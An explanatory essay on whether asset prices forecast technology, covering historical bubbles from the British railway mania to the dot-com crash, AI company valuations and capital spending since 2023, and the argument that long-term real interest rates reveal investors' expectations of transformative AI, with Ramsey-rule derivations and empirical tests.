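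Some prices around 2000 are harder to defend. In March 2000 the network equipment maker 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so the Palm shares due to the holder of one 3Com share were worth more than $140. Yet a 3Com share closed at about $82, implying that the rest of 3Com was worth about minus $60 a share. A change in discount rates cannot explain this, because both prices applied to the same Palm shares. Sceptics could not easily bet against Palm, since few of its shares were available to borrow. The case, which Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler documented in 2003, shows that at least some buyers of internet-era shares paid far too much, but not that the whole market did.

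*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, studies over a million patents and finds that during bubbles an invention raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although the invention hurt their profits. The paper's explanation is that investors disagree about which firms will succeed. Suppose ten firms compete for a market worth $100 billion and only one can win. If each firm's shareholders are the people who give it a 30% chance, the ten firms are together valued at $300 billion, three times what the market is worth, even if every shareholder is right about its size.

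### British railways in the 1840s

Share prices of established British railways rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845. By the end of 1850 they were 27% below their January 1843 level, according to Campbell (2012), *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*. Shares in other companies rose 16% by the August 1845 peak and kept most of the gain. The table, based on data from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, shows what happened to the railways themselves.

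| Year | Miles Parliament authorised | Investment (£m) | Miles in service | Revenue (£m) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1860 | | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Investors were right that people would use railways. Revenue nearly tripled between 1843 and 1850, despite a famine and a financial crisis, and doubled again by 1860. But the companies had built too much track too quickly. Investment peaked at 7.3% of GDP in 1847, and revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. By 1850 the industry had invested £246 million. A 10% annual return on that would have required £24.6 million, nearly twice the industry's total revenue before wages, coal and repairs. The railway in which Charlotte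 Brontë held shares had paid a 10% dividend for some years. Its shares rose from £50 to £120, then fell to £20 by late 1849.

Odlyzko argues that for several years investors ignored trustworthy figures showing that demand could not produce the profits they expected. There were plenty of critics, but the most influential misjudged the danger, so their warnings did not persuade people. Recent experience also misled investors. A smaller railway mania in the 1830s had crashed too, but many of its lines later succeeded, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, counts it as a rare wildly speculative boom that was profitable for investors. Someone who had lived through it had reason to think that a fall in railway shares was temporary.

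Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, disputes that the market was inefficient. Campbell compared the share prices of railways and other companies in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, allowing for dividends, size and risk. Railways looked overpriced in between 31 and 110 of those weeks, depending on the method. The gap disappeared in every week once Campbell also allowed for each company's dividend growth over the following years. Average railway dividends rose from 4.3% of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

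In the 2012 paper, Campbell concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted. They predicted dividends a few years ahead but not further. For anyone who wants a long-run forecast, short-sightedness is just as bad as irrationality. Campbell's main dataset covers only railways already operating in 1843, and the paper examines the pricing of newly promoted railways separately.

Investors might have seen further by looking more closely at public information. Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new line in 1844–46, more than three times the length of the network in 1845, and anyone could have asked whether there would be enough passengers. But share prices peaked in August 1845, before the record year for authorisations, so investors had started to reassess fairly early. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very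 few naive investors in the shareholder records, and railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

Investors in the railway boom were right about the direction of the technology, but their timing was off by at least a decade and the profits they expected were much too large. They also picked the wrong companies, since shares in banks, insurers and canals bought in 1843 did better over the next eight years than shares in established railways.

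### The 1920s

American shares lost about 80% of their real value in the three years after their 1929 peak. In *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930), the economist Irving Fisher defended the pre-crash prices, partly by pointing to inventions. He quoted the head of the US patent office, who said the country had granted more patents in the previous ten years than in the century after 1789. Patent counts are a poor guide to profits, but later research suggests that Fisher was partly right.

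Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, estimated how much investors paid for companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors paid significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of inventions as well as their number. Innovation was an important driver of the boom in the late 1920s. The crash did not significantly reduce the value of patents relative to buildings and machines, so investors seem to have cut the price of all these assets together. That fits the view that the Depression, rather than disappointment with technology, caused the losses.

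Companies kept inventing during the 1930s. DuPont's chemists first made nylon in 1935, and Nicholas finds that firms built up many influential patents during the recovery. Yet shares in high-technology firms earned no significant excess returns for most of the decade. This may be because investors had already paid for the inventions they expected, or because the Depression kept these firms from profiting for years.

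There is also some evidence of a fad, though it fits Pástor and Veronesi's model too. *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* finds that, even before the boom, share prices moved together more than the companies' shared prospects would explain, and that they did so significantly more during it. This would happen if excited crowds bought every fashionable share at once. But Pástor and Veronesi's model also predicts that shares will move together more as a technology spreads, because a change in the discount rate affects all of them.

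Investors in the 1920s were right about the direction of the technology, and apparently about which companies had good inventions. But the boom gave forecasters little advance warning of the productivity gains from electricity, because both came in the same decade. Share prices in 1929 made sense only if no depression followed. The boom may also have helped to cause the progress that investors expected. *Why Schumpeter was Right* (Nicholas, 2004) finds that a well-functioning capital market raised the rate of innovation in the period. British investors had likewise paid for the railway network that later generations used, so a boom can partly bring about what investors expect while losing them money.

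### The internet after the crash

The number of web servers grew from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001, then more than doubled to 65 million by mid-2005, during and after the crash. Investors in the 1990s were right about the direction of the technology, but their timing was poor, since the NASDAQ did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015.

Companies also overestimated how much equipment the internet would soon need. They spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States, and much of that fibre was still unused in 2009. Pástor and Veronesi call this significant overinvestment. They acknowledge that their model cannot explain it, because investors in the model put only a negligible amount into the new technology before adoption. They also accept that irrationality may have contributed to the overinvestment and the share boom, but they doubt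 it explains the rise in beta.

Share prices at the peak of the dot-com boom valued both AOL and Amazon highly and gave no useful indication of which would last. In January 2000 AOL, then the largest American internet provider, agreed to buy the media company Time Warner for about $182 billion in its own shares. The combined company reported a loss of nearly $99 billion for 2002. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% between late 1999 and late 2001, but it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

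### AI shares and valuations since 2023

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, was worth about $1 trillion in mid-2023 and $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors who bought shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, valued it at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later.

Under the formula given earlier, P = D/(k − g), a company worth $5 trillion has to be able to pay its owners $200 billion next year if the discount rate k is 8% and long-run growth g is 4%. If investors expect growth of 6%, $100 billion is enough. Nvidia's profit in the year to January 2025 was about $73 billion. We cannot tell from the price alone whether investors expected a large jump in profits soon or slower growth for much longer.

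Good news about AI does not always raise the share prices of AI companies. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had trained cheaply. The release was a sign that AI would spread faster and that its users would get more of the benefit. Goldman Sachs reports that investors later became more selective and moved out of AI infrastructure companies that were borrowing to build and whose operating earnings were under pressure.

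Economists can roughly estimate expected growth from the value of the whole market. In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter add a 5% risk premium to the 2.7% yield on thirty-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds and round the resulting discount rate to 8%. Subtracting the dividend yield gives long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation. Dividends cannot grow that fast forever unless the economy eventually does too, but professional forecasters expect the economy to grow about 2% a year.

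That 7% depends heavily on the inputs. Without the rounding it is 6.6%, and with a risk premium of 3% it is 4.6%. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, and if buybacks returned as much as dividends, the estimate with the 3% premium would fall to 3.6%. Because the risk premium can't be observed, the same share prices could reflect either an AI boom or fairly ordinary growth that investors consider safe. In Wachter and Wachter's own model, if investors have a risk aversion of 3 and AI comes to dominate the economy, the risk premium rises by about 3 percentage points, because shares then depend on uncertain AI breakthroughs. That would push prices down even as expected growth rose.

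### Company investment as a forecast

Executives also make an implicit forecast when they decide how much to build. Wachter and Wachter infer the 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP, and $1,090 billion in 2027. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

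The calculation assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and that spending in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The firms then had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. In the model, a firm's ideal stock of capital is proportional to its productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor B, the firms want 620B. They have to expand to that level and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 is then

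$$620 \times (0.25 + B - 1 + 3 \times 0.25B) = 2{,}452$$

This gives B ≈ 2.7. B is not very sensitive to how fast the equipment wears out. If the equipment lasts six years instead of four, B is 2.3.

Most of the $2,452 billion had not yet been spent when Wachter and Wachter wrote. Only a quarter of it was for 2024 and 2025, and the 2027 figure is their estimate, because none of the firms had published formal guidance for that year. Forecasts for 2026 had been rising, however. In February, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the four largest spenders' plans at around $650 billion, and by June Wachter and Wachter put them at $690 billion.

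The model also implies that the firms must earn 40 cents a year for every dollar of capital to justify the spending, because the capital loses 25% of its value a year and has to return 15%. The capital stock would be about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2027, so it would have to generate about $670 billion a year after paying for staff and electricity. By the same calculation, the 2022 capital stock needed to generate about $250 billion.

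A 2.7-fold productivity gain in the AI sector would raise GDP by only about 5%, since the sector was about 3% of the economy before the boom. Wachter and Wachter get a larger increase by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
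| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average of the three GDP outcomes is 26%, mostly from the assumed jumps. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance of a jump because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Investment data support only the first row, and only if the executives are right.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the five firms are building for overlapping markets, and that each may be counting on a larger share than all of them can have at once. When they apply the method to one firm at a time, B ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. It is hard to read such different figures as estimates of the same technology, and the differences may partly reflect how much business each firm hopes to take from the others. Firms with market power might also invest too little, in which case the estimate of 2.7 would be too low.

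The same reasoning would have gone badly wrong for British railways. Companies increased their yearly investment ninefold between 1843 and 1847, which would have suggested an enormous rise in the productivity of railway capital at a time when revenue per mile was falling. Railway demand did catch up. By 1860, revenue was 5.9 times its 1843 level and invested capital was 5.2 times. AI companies have less time to wait for demand, because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, while railway tracks last for decades.

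Building data centres also raises GDP whether or not they become profitable. AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026). In the fourth quarter, investment in computer and communications equipment rose by 61%, while investment in other equipment fell by 17%. If executives throughout the economy expected an imminent productivity boom, more of them would probably be investing. They may be waiting to see how well AI works, as the old sector does in Pástor and Veronesi's model, or spending on software and reorganisation instead of machines.

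A fall in AI share prices would also be hard to interpret. Investors might have lost faith in the technology, or competition might have passed the gains to customers. In Pástor and Veronesi's account, a fall could even mean that AI was about to spread through the whole economy. In that case, the beta of AI companies and the volatility of the rest of the market should both rise. If AI companies had just turned out to be less profitable than investors had hoped, there would be no particular reason for other shares to become riskier.

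## The argument that expected growth raises real interest rates

Share prices depend both on what investors expect from a technology and on which companies they think will profit from it. A government bond pays the same sum whichever companies profit. In January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates are therefore the best place to look for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

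The argument starts with consumption smoothing, the preference for steady consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow more. People who expect everyone to be dead in twenty years also have little reason to save. Interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend, so either belief would make long-term real rates high if it were widely held among investors. In January 2023 those rates were low. Chow and his coauthors concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years or were making an enormous mistake.

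Ten months later, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defined the two cases more exactly. Aligned AI, whose goals match human values, makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. The argument covers only these extremes. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview by the economist Seth Benzell and Fradkin, Benzell objected that AI could automate most jobs and still leave interest rates low. Halperin replied that such a scenario was a big deal but not the one the paper was about.

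### The Ramsey rule

The link between growth and interest rates follows from how a household divides its consumption between two years. The household consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−1/σ) to someone who already consumes C, where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If σ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next unit. The household is also impatient, so it discounts the value of next year's consumption at a rate ρ.

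Suppose the household saves one more unit. It gives up something worth C₀^(−1/σ) today. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, where r is the real interest rate, and each is worth C₁^(−1/σ)/(1 + ρ) from today's point of view. If the gain is larger than the loss, the household should save more, and if it is smaller, the household should save less. At the best choice the two are equal:

$$C_0^{-1/\sigma} = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\,C_1^{-1/\sigma}$$

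This condition is an example of an Euler equation. If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ is (1 + g)C₀, and the condition becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^(1/σ). For small rates, that is approximately

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Economists call the link between expected growth and real interest rates the Ramsey rule. A single household takes the interest rate as given and changes its saving, but a whole country cannot consume next year's output today without borrowing abroad. If everyone learns that they will be much richer next year and tries to borrow against that income, the interest rate has to rise until people are content to wait.

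With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth gives 31%. None of the real rates that Chow and colleagues collected exceeded 5%. The result depends on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation, reports that a review of 2,735 published estimates found an average of 0.594 for the United States. At that value, 30% growth would give a rate of about 52%. Even with σ at 2, the rate would be 16%, so a boom that everyone expected would show clearly in interest rates.

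Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when the future is unclear. If growth follows a bell curve in logarithms, the rule becomes

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma} - \frac{\text{Var}}{2\sigma^2}$$

where Var is the variance of yearly growth. For ordinary growth this term is tiny. With σ at 1 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But suppose AI raised average growth by one point and also raised the standard deviation to about 14 points. The two effects would cancel, and the interest rate would not move. Uncertainty that lasts has a stronger effect. If nobody knows what average growth over the next thirty years will be, a standard deviation of 2.6 points in that average is enough to cancel a one-point rise in the thirty-year yield.

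Chow and colleagues find that the link between growth and real rates holds in several families of models, including those where people cannot insure their incomes and those where each generation lives for only two periods. The link breaks if extra consumption stays just as valuable as people get richer, for example because new products keep them wanting more. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* makes this objection, but accepts that low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

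Firms that expect a productivity boom may also borrow to invest in it, which could push rates up further. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition between households for the gains. In this model, households expect AI to take over human work, and the richer a household is when that happens, the more AI labour it will control. This gives them an extra reason to own capital, so they will lend money only at a high interest rate. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model. In a later paper by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

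### How the risk of extinction enters

To include extinction, let s be the probability that humanity survives until next year. Savings are useless to people who are dead, so the benefit of saving shrinks by the factor s:

$$1 = \frac{s}{1+\rho}\; E\!\left[\frac{u'(C_1)}{u'(C_0)}\right](1+r)$$

Here u′(C) is the value of an extra unit of consumption, and E is the average over possible futures in which people survive. A lower s requires a higher r. In the example with 1% growth, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise the real interest rate from 2% to 7.4%.

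Chow and colleagues give a starker example, in which someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at an interest rate of zero, the expected repayment is only $5, because nobody will be around to repay the loan if extinction happens. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the interest rate reaches 100%.

The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates. Suppose σ is 1 and there is a 1% chance each year that consumption will halve. An extra unit of consumption would be worth twice as much after the disaster, so people save more to prepare for it, and the interest rate falls by about one point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise the rate by about one point. Bond yields reflect both risks from AI, so they might not change if investors worried equally about losing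 their livelihoods and their lives.

Nobody has good direct evidence that extinction risk raises interest rates, because there is no reliable record of how that risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In a separate experiment there, people invested more in farming after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but not how a whole economy would respond, because a person facing an early death can still borrow from or lend to people who are not.

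Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that extinction and extreme abundance have the same effect on bond prices. A bond's payment is worth nothing if humans are extinct or if everyone can already consume as much as they like. A high interest rate therefore would not reveal which of these futures investors had in mind.

### Low rates in January 2023

At the end of 2022, the real yield on the thirty-year US Treasury bond was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. A hundred-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3%, even though its payments were not protected from inflation.

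Chow and colleagues compared these yields with those that popular AI forecasts would imply. They took their probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who uses trends in computing power to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. They assumed a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. If transformative AI arrived, there was a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. Without transformative AI, growth stayed at 1.8%. In their model, the thirty-year real yield was 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, and the table shows how much different forecasts raised it.

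| Forecast of transformative AI | Rise in thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Raising the proportion of unaligned AI from 0% to 100% moved the predicted yield only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because investors give little weight to payments in a future with either aligned or unaligned AI.

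In these results, the yield rises by about the yearly chance that AI arrives. A 50% chance of AI within five years is about a 13% chance each year, and it raises the yield by 13 percentage points. A 50% chance within ten years is about 6.7% a year, and it raises the yield by 6.5 points. If a bond will be almost worthless to its owner once AI arrives, the yearly chance of AI works like a yearly risk of default, and lenders demand about that much extra interest.

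Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. They also thought investors did not consider it especially likely within 30 to 50 years. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates or borrow while rates were low. They estimated how much money was at stake using duration, which is roughly the percentage fall in a bond's price when its yield rises by one percentage point. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds with an average duration of 4 years, so a three-point rise in yields would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would come from bonds lasting more than ten years, so they estimated that $1 trillion was at stake.

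They argued that well-informed traders were unlikely to have left the price wrong when so much was at stake, though obstacles to trading could have stopped them from correcting it. Their examples of market foresight included Alchian's inference about lithium and the share price of the company responsible for the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Both concern a single firm over a few days or months. The post lists tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

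The choice between "investors don't expect it" and "investors are wrong" also leaves out the possibility that investors thought transformative AI fairly unlikely but far from impossible, a belief that barely affects bond yields.

### How a chance of explosive growth affects a thirty-year yield

Suppose that growth is 1% a year and will jump to 30% after twenty years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real interest rate will be 2% for twenty years and 31% for the next ten. A thirty-year bond has to pay about the average of those rates:

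$$\frac{20\times 2\% + 10\times 31\%}{30} \approx 11.7\%$$

If interest compounds continuously, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $54.88 in the ordinary world and $3.02 in the world with the jump. Now suppose investors think the jump has probability p. The bond's price is the average of those two prices, weighted by probability, and its yield y follows from the price:

$$P = (1-p)\times 54.88 + p\times 3.02, \qquad y = -\frac{1}{30}\ln\frac{P}{100}$$

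In the table of results, the fourth column covers the scenario with extinction in year 20 instead of the jump, and the last column shows the interest rate that the bond market implies for the final ten years alone.

| Chance of the jump | Bond price | Thirty-year yield | Yield if extinction instead | Implied rate, years 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | $49.70 | 2.33% | 2.35% | 3.0% |
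| 20% | $44.51 | 2.70% | 2.74% | 4.1% |
| 50% | $28.95 | 4.13% | 4.31% | 8.4% |
| 100% | $3.02 | 11.7% | no finite yield | 31% |

A 20% chance of the largest economic boom in history raises the thirty-year yield by only 0.7 points. Averaging the yields with and without the boom, weighted by their probabilities, would give a rise of almost 2 points, to 3.9%. That average is wrong because a dollar is worth more to investors when they have less to spend. After thirty years, people consume 1.35 times as much as today without the boom and 24.5 times as much with it, so a dollar is worth 18 times less to them if the boom happens. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the 80% chance that there is no boom.

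The size of the boom has little effect on the yield for the same reason. If the jump happens, the bond is already almost worthless, so a bigger boom can reduce its value only slightly further. With a 20% chance of a boom, no boom of any size could raise the thirty-year yield above 2.74%. The date also has little effect, since moving the jump from year 20 to year 10 at the same 20% chance would raise the yield only from 2.70% to 2.74%. Comparing bonds of different lengths would show the date much better, because a jump in year 10 would also raise the yields of fifteen- and twenty-year bonds. This is why Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he would want to see yields at several horizons.

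#### Working back from a yield to a probability

If the bond is worth nothing after AI arrives, the calculation also runs backwards. A thirty-year yield that is Δ higher because of AI implies a probability of about

$$p = 1 - e^{-30\Delta}$$

A rise of one point would mean a 26% chance of transformative AI, and a rise of two points a 45% chance. But using the formula requires knowing how much of the yield is due to AI, and small errors in that estimate lead to very different probabilities. In 2022 the thirty-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6%. Attributing the whole rise to AI would mean that investors went in one year from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 45% chance. Chow and colleagues thought it much more plausible that high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy had raised rates.

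Their model also predicted a yield of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, when the actual yield was 1.6%. They acknowledge that such simple models are known to overpredict rates, and they rely on how much AI changes the predicted rate rather than on the rate itself. But the model's error of 1.2 percentage points is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. Yields could therefore be low despite a substantial probability of transformative AI if other forces, such as demand for safe assets, were holding rates down.

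Real yields in January 2023 were strong evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, but weak evidence about whether they gave it a 5% or a 25% chance in the following thirty years. If investors had thought it as likely as not by 2027, the thirty-year real yield would have been around 15%, and no plausible error in the model could explain the gap between that and the actual yield. If they had given it a 10% chance by 2043, the yield would have been half a percentage point higher, which is less than it moved in an ordinary year.

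Halperin now describes the argument as a sanity check, especially for the very shortest forecasts. He declined to turn market prices into probabilities when Benzell and Fradkin pressed him. He gave the ten-year real yield as 1.8% and the thirty-year as 2.6%, and said that a rise of another percentage point would surprise and interest him.

Halperin thinks asset prices are roughly an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, so bond yields also reflect some people's beliefs more than others'. On this view, if people who are certain of the jump owned a tenth of all wealth and everyone else thought it impossible, the thirty-year yield would be 2.33%, the same as if everyone gave the jump a 10% chance. That is only a third of a percentage point higher than if no one expected the jump.

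### Evidence that expected growth raises real rates

Past data can show whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, as the Ramsey rule implies. The answer matters for central banks as well as for forecasting AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among US Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI will affect the natural rate, the short-term real rate that will prevail once temporary disturbances have passed.

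Chow and colleagues first compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth. Based on this pattern, the American ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 was consistent with growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% with growth of 0.7%. Chow and colleagues warn against taking these figures seriously.

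The four countries' growth rates move together, and consecutive observations cover mostly the same years. Only Britain and the United States have data at the twenty-year horizon, and the British series, which starts in 1986, is too short to contain two complete twenty-year spans that don't overlap. Population ageing and other slow changes could also have lowered both growth and interest rates over the same period.

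The 2023 draft provides a better test because it uses growth forecasts made at the time, which are closer to the expectations the theory is about. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which regularly surveys professional forecasters about the next ten years. Its data cover 89 countries over about thirty years. For 14 countries, Chow and colleagues measured the real interest rate using the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they subtracted the forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds.

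They then estimated how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth is one percentage point higher. The table gives these coefficients for differences in level and for changes over time.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP | Linked bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
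| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because taking changes cancels out any constant error in measuring a country's real rate. The average coefficient across all the changes is 0.53, and 0.56 for inflation-linked bonds alone.

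If households follow the Ramsey rule, the coefficient should equal 1/σ. A value of 0.56 implies that σ is about 1.8, three times the American average in the review that *GATE* cites. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, since professional forecasts measure investors' expectations imperfectly, and noise in an explanatory variable usually pushes its coefficient towards zero. Taken literally, the estimate means that a rise in growth from 1% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 16 points rather than 29, which would still be far outside historical experience.

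Applying these estimates to transformative AI also requires a very large extrapolation. Growth forecasts for ten years ahead usually change by a fraction of a percentage point, and the main estimates exclude every case in which the GDP forecast changed by more than half a point from one survey to the next. Chow and colleagues excluded these cases because interest rates are hard to measure in turbulent times, and they report that the coefficients keep their signs and mostly stay significant when the cases are included. But transformative AI would cause exactly this kind of sudden, large change in growth expectations, so the main estimates are least informative about the situation the argument concerns.

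Expected growth also explains only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates, depending on the measure and the time span. The fit is best for changes in expected consumption over five years, which have the least short-term noise. So even an investor who knew that the average coefficient was right would have trouble telling from a one-point rise in yields whether growth expectations had changed.

Adjusting for default risk adds another source of error. Some governments in the sample might not repay their debts, so their bonds' yields include compensation for that risk. To remove it, Chow and colleagues used the price of credit default swaps, which are insurance against default. They assumed that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default, so a swap that costs 1% a year implies about a 2.5% chance of default each year. They subtracted the full 2.5 points from the yield, although a lender's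 expected loss is only 1 point. Subtracting the swap's price instead gave results that were still significant and in the same direction.

#### Correlation and cause

Growth expectations and interest rates could move together because something else, such as a financial crisis, changes both. To test whether expected growth itself raises rates, Chow and colleagues planned to use the patent values that Kogan and colleagues estimated from share prices. News of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, so any resulting rise in real rates would be due to expected growth. In their November 2023 draft, they state that announcements of new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates, but they give no estimates and mark the section as in progress.

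The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, claims in its abstract that higher long-term growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version's results more cautiously, as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. The correlation is well supported, but the causal claim depends on the patent test or a similar one, because the regressions in the 2023 draft cannot establish causation.

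### Studies that find a weak link or none

Several other studies have failed to find that growth raises real rates. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) concluded that the link between the equilibrium real rate and trend growth is much weaker than economists widely believe. Lunsford and West (2019) studied more than 30 possible influences on American real rates, mostly with data from 1890 to 2016. Population measures were correlated with real rates as theory predicts, but TFP growth had a mildly negative correlation with them. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) examined long-term real rates from 1311 to 2022 and found a slow decline. Income per person barely grew for most of that period and then began growing much faster in the nineteenth century, so the Ramsey rule alone would predict a rise in rates.

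Chow and colleagues say that these studies measure the wrong thing. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to estimate the inflation that lenders expected in order to calculate the real rate, and many used a statistical rule that predicts future inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, and such a rule would predict about the same for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. If a one-year bond yielded 5%, its real rate would be 1.3% using the rule and 2.3% using the professional forecast.

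Errors of this kind were probably larger in the past, when wars and changes of currency could make prices jump. These errors, and the risk that a government would not repay, make rates from before 1900 harder to interpret. Schmelzing's estimates show a sharp rise in real rates during the Napoleonic Wars, which may reflect lenders' fears that governments would lose. If default risk fell over the centuries, yields would have fallen too, even if the safe rate had not. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may also have become more patient, which lowers ρ and could hide the effect of faster growth.

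The measurement critique explains a weak relationship between growth and real rates better than a negative one. Random errors in estimated inflation would weaken a positive relationship but not reverse it. To make it negative, the errors would have to be systematically related to growth, which is possible but needs evidence. Inflation-linked bonds provide a cleaner measure of real rates, but they trade less easily than ordinary bonds, their yields include a term premium, and some guarantee a minimum payment if prices fall. Their history is also much shorter, since the American data begin only in 1999 and the British data in 1985, and it contains no growth boom larger than that of the late 1990s.

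Short-term and long-term rates may also behave differently. When a central bank raises its interest rate above the level the economy can sustain, borrowing becomes expensive and growth slows, because prices and wages take time to adjust. High real rates can therefore cause low growth over a few years. High expected growth should cause high real rates only over longer periods, after prices and wages have adjusted. Studies that use short-term rates mix the two effects, and Andrews and Farboodi note that the earlier research used short-term rates, other ways of estimating inflation, or both. This explanation does not apply to the results of Rogoff and his coauthors, who studied long-term rates.

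The Ramsey rule also concerns expected growth, while many of the older studies use actual growth. The two can differ for years, as they did in the late 1990s, when professional forecasters were slow to notice that productivity was growing faster. If lenders were equally slow, real rates would have had little connection with actual growth, even if every lender had followed the rule exactly.

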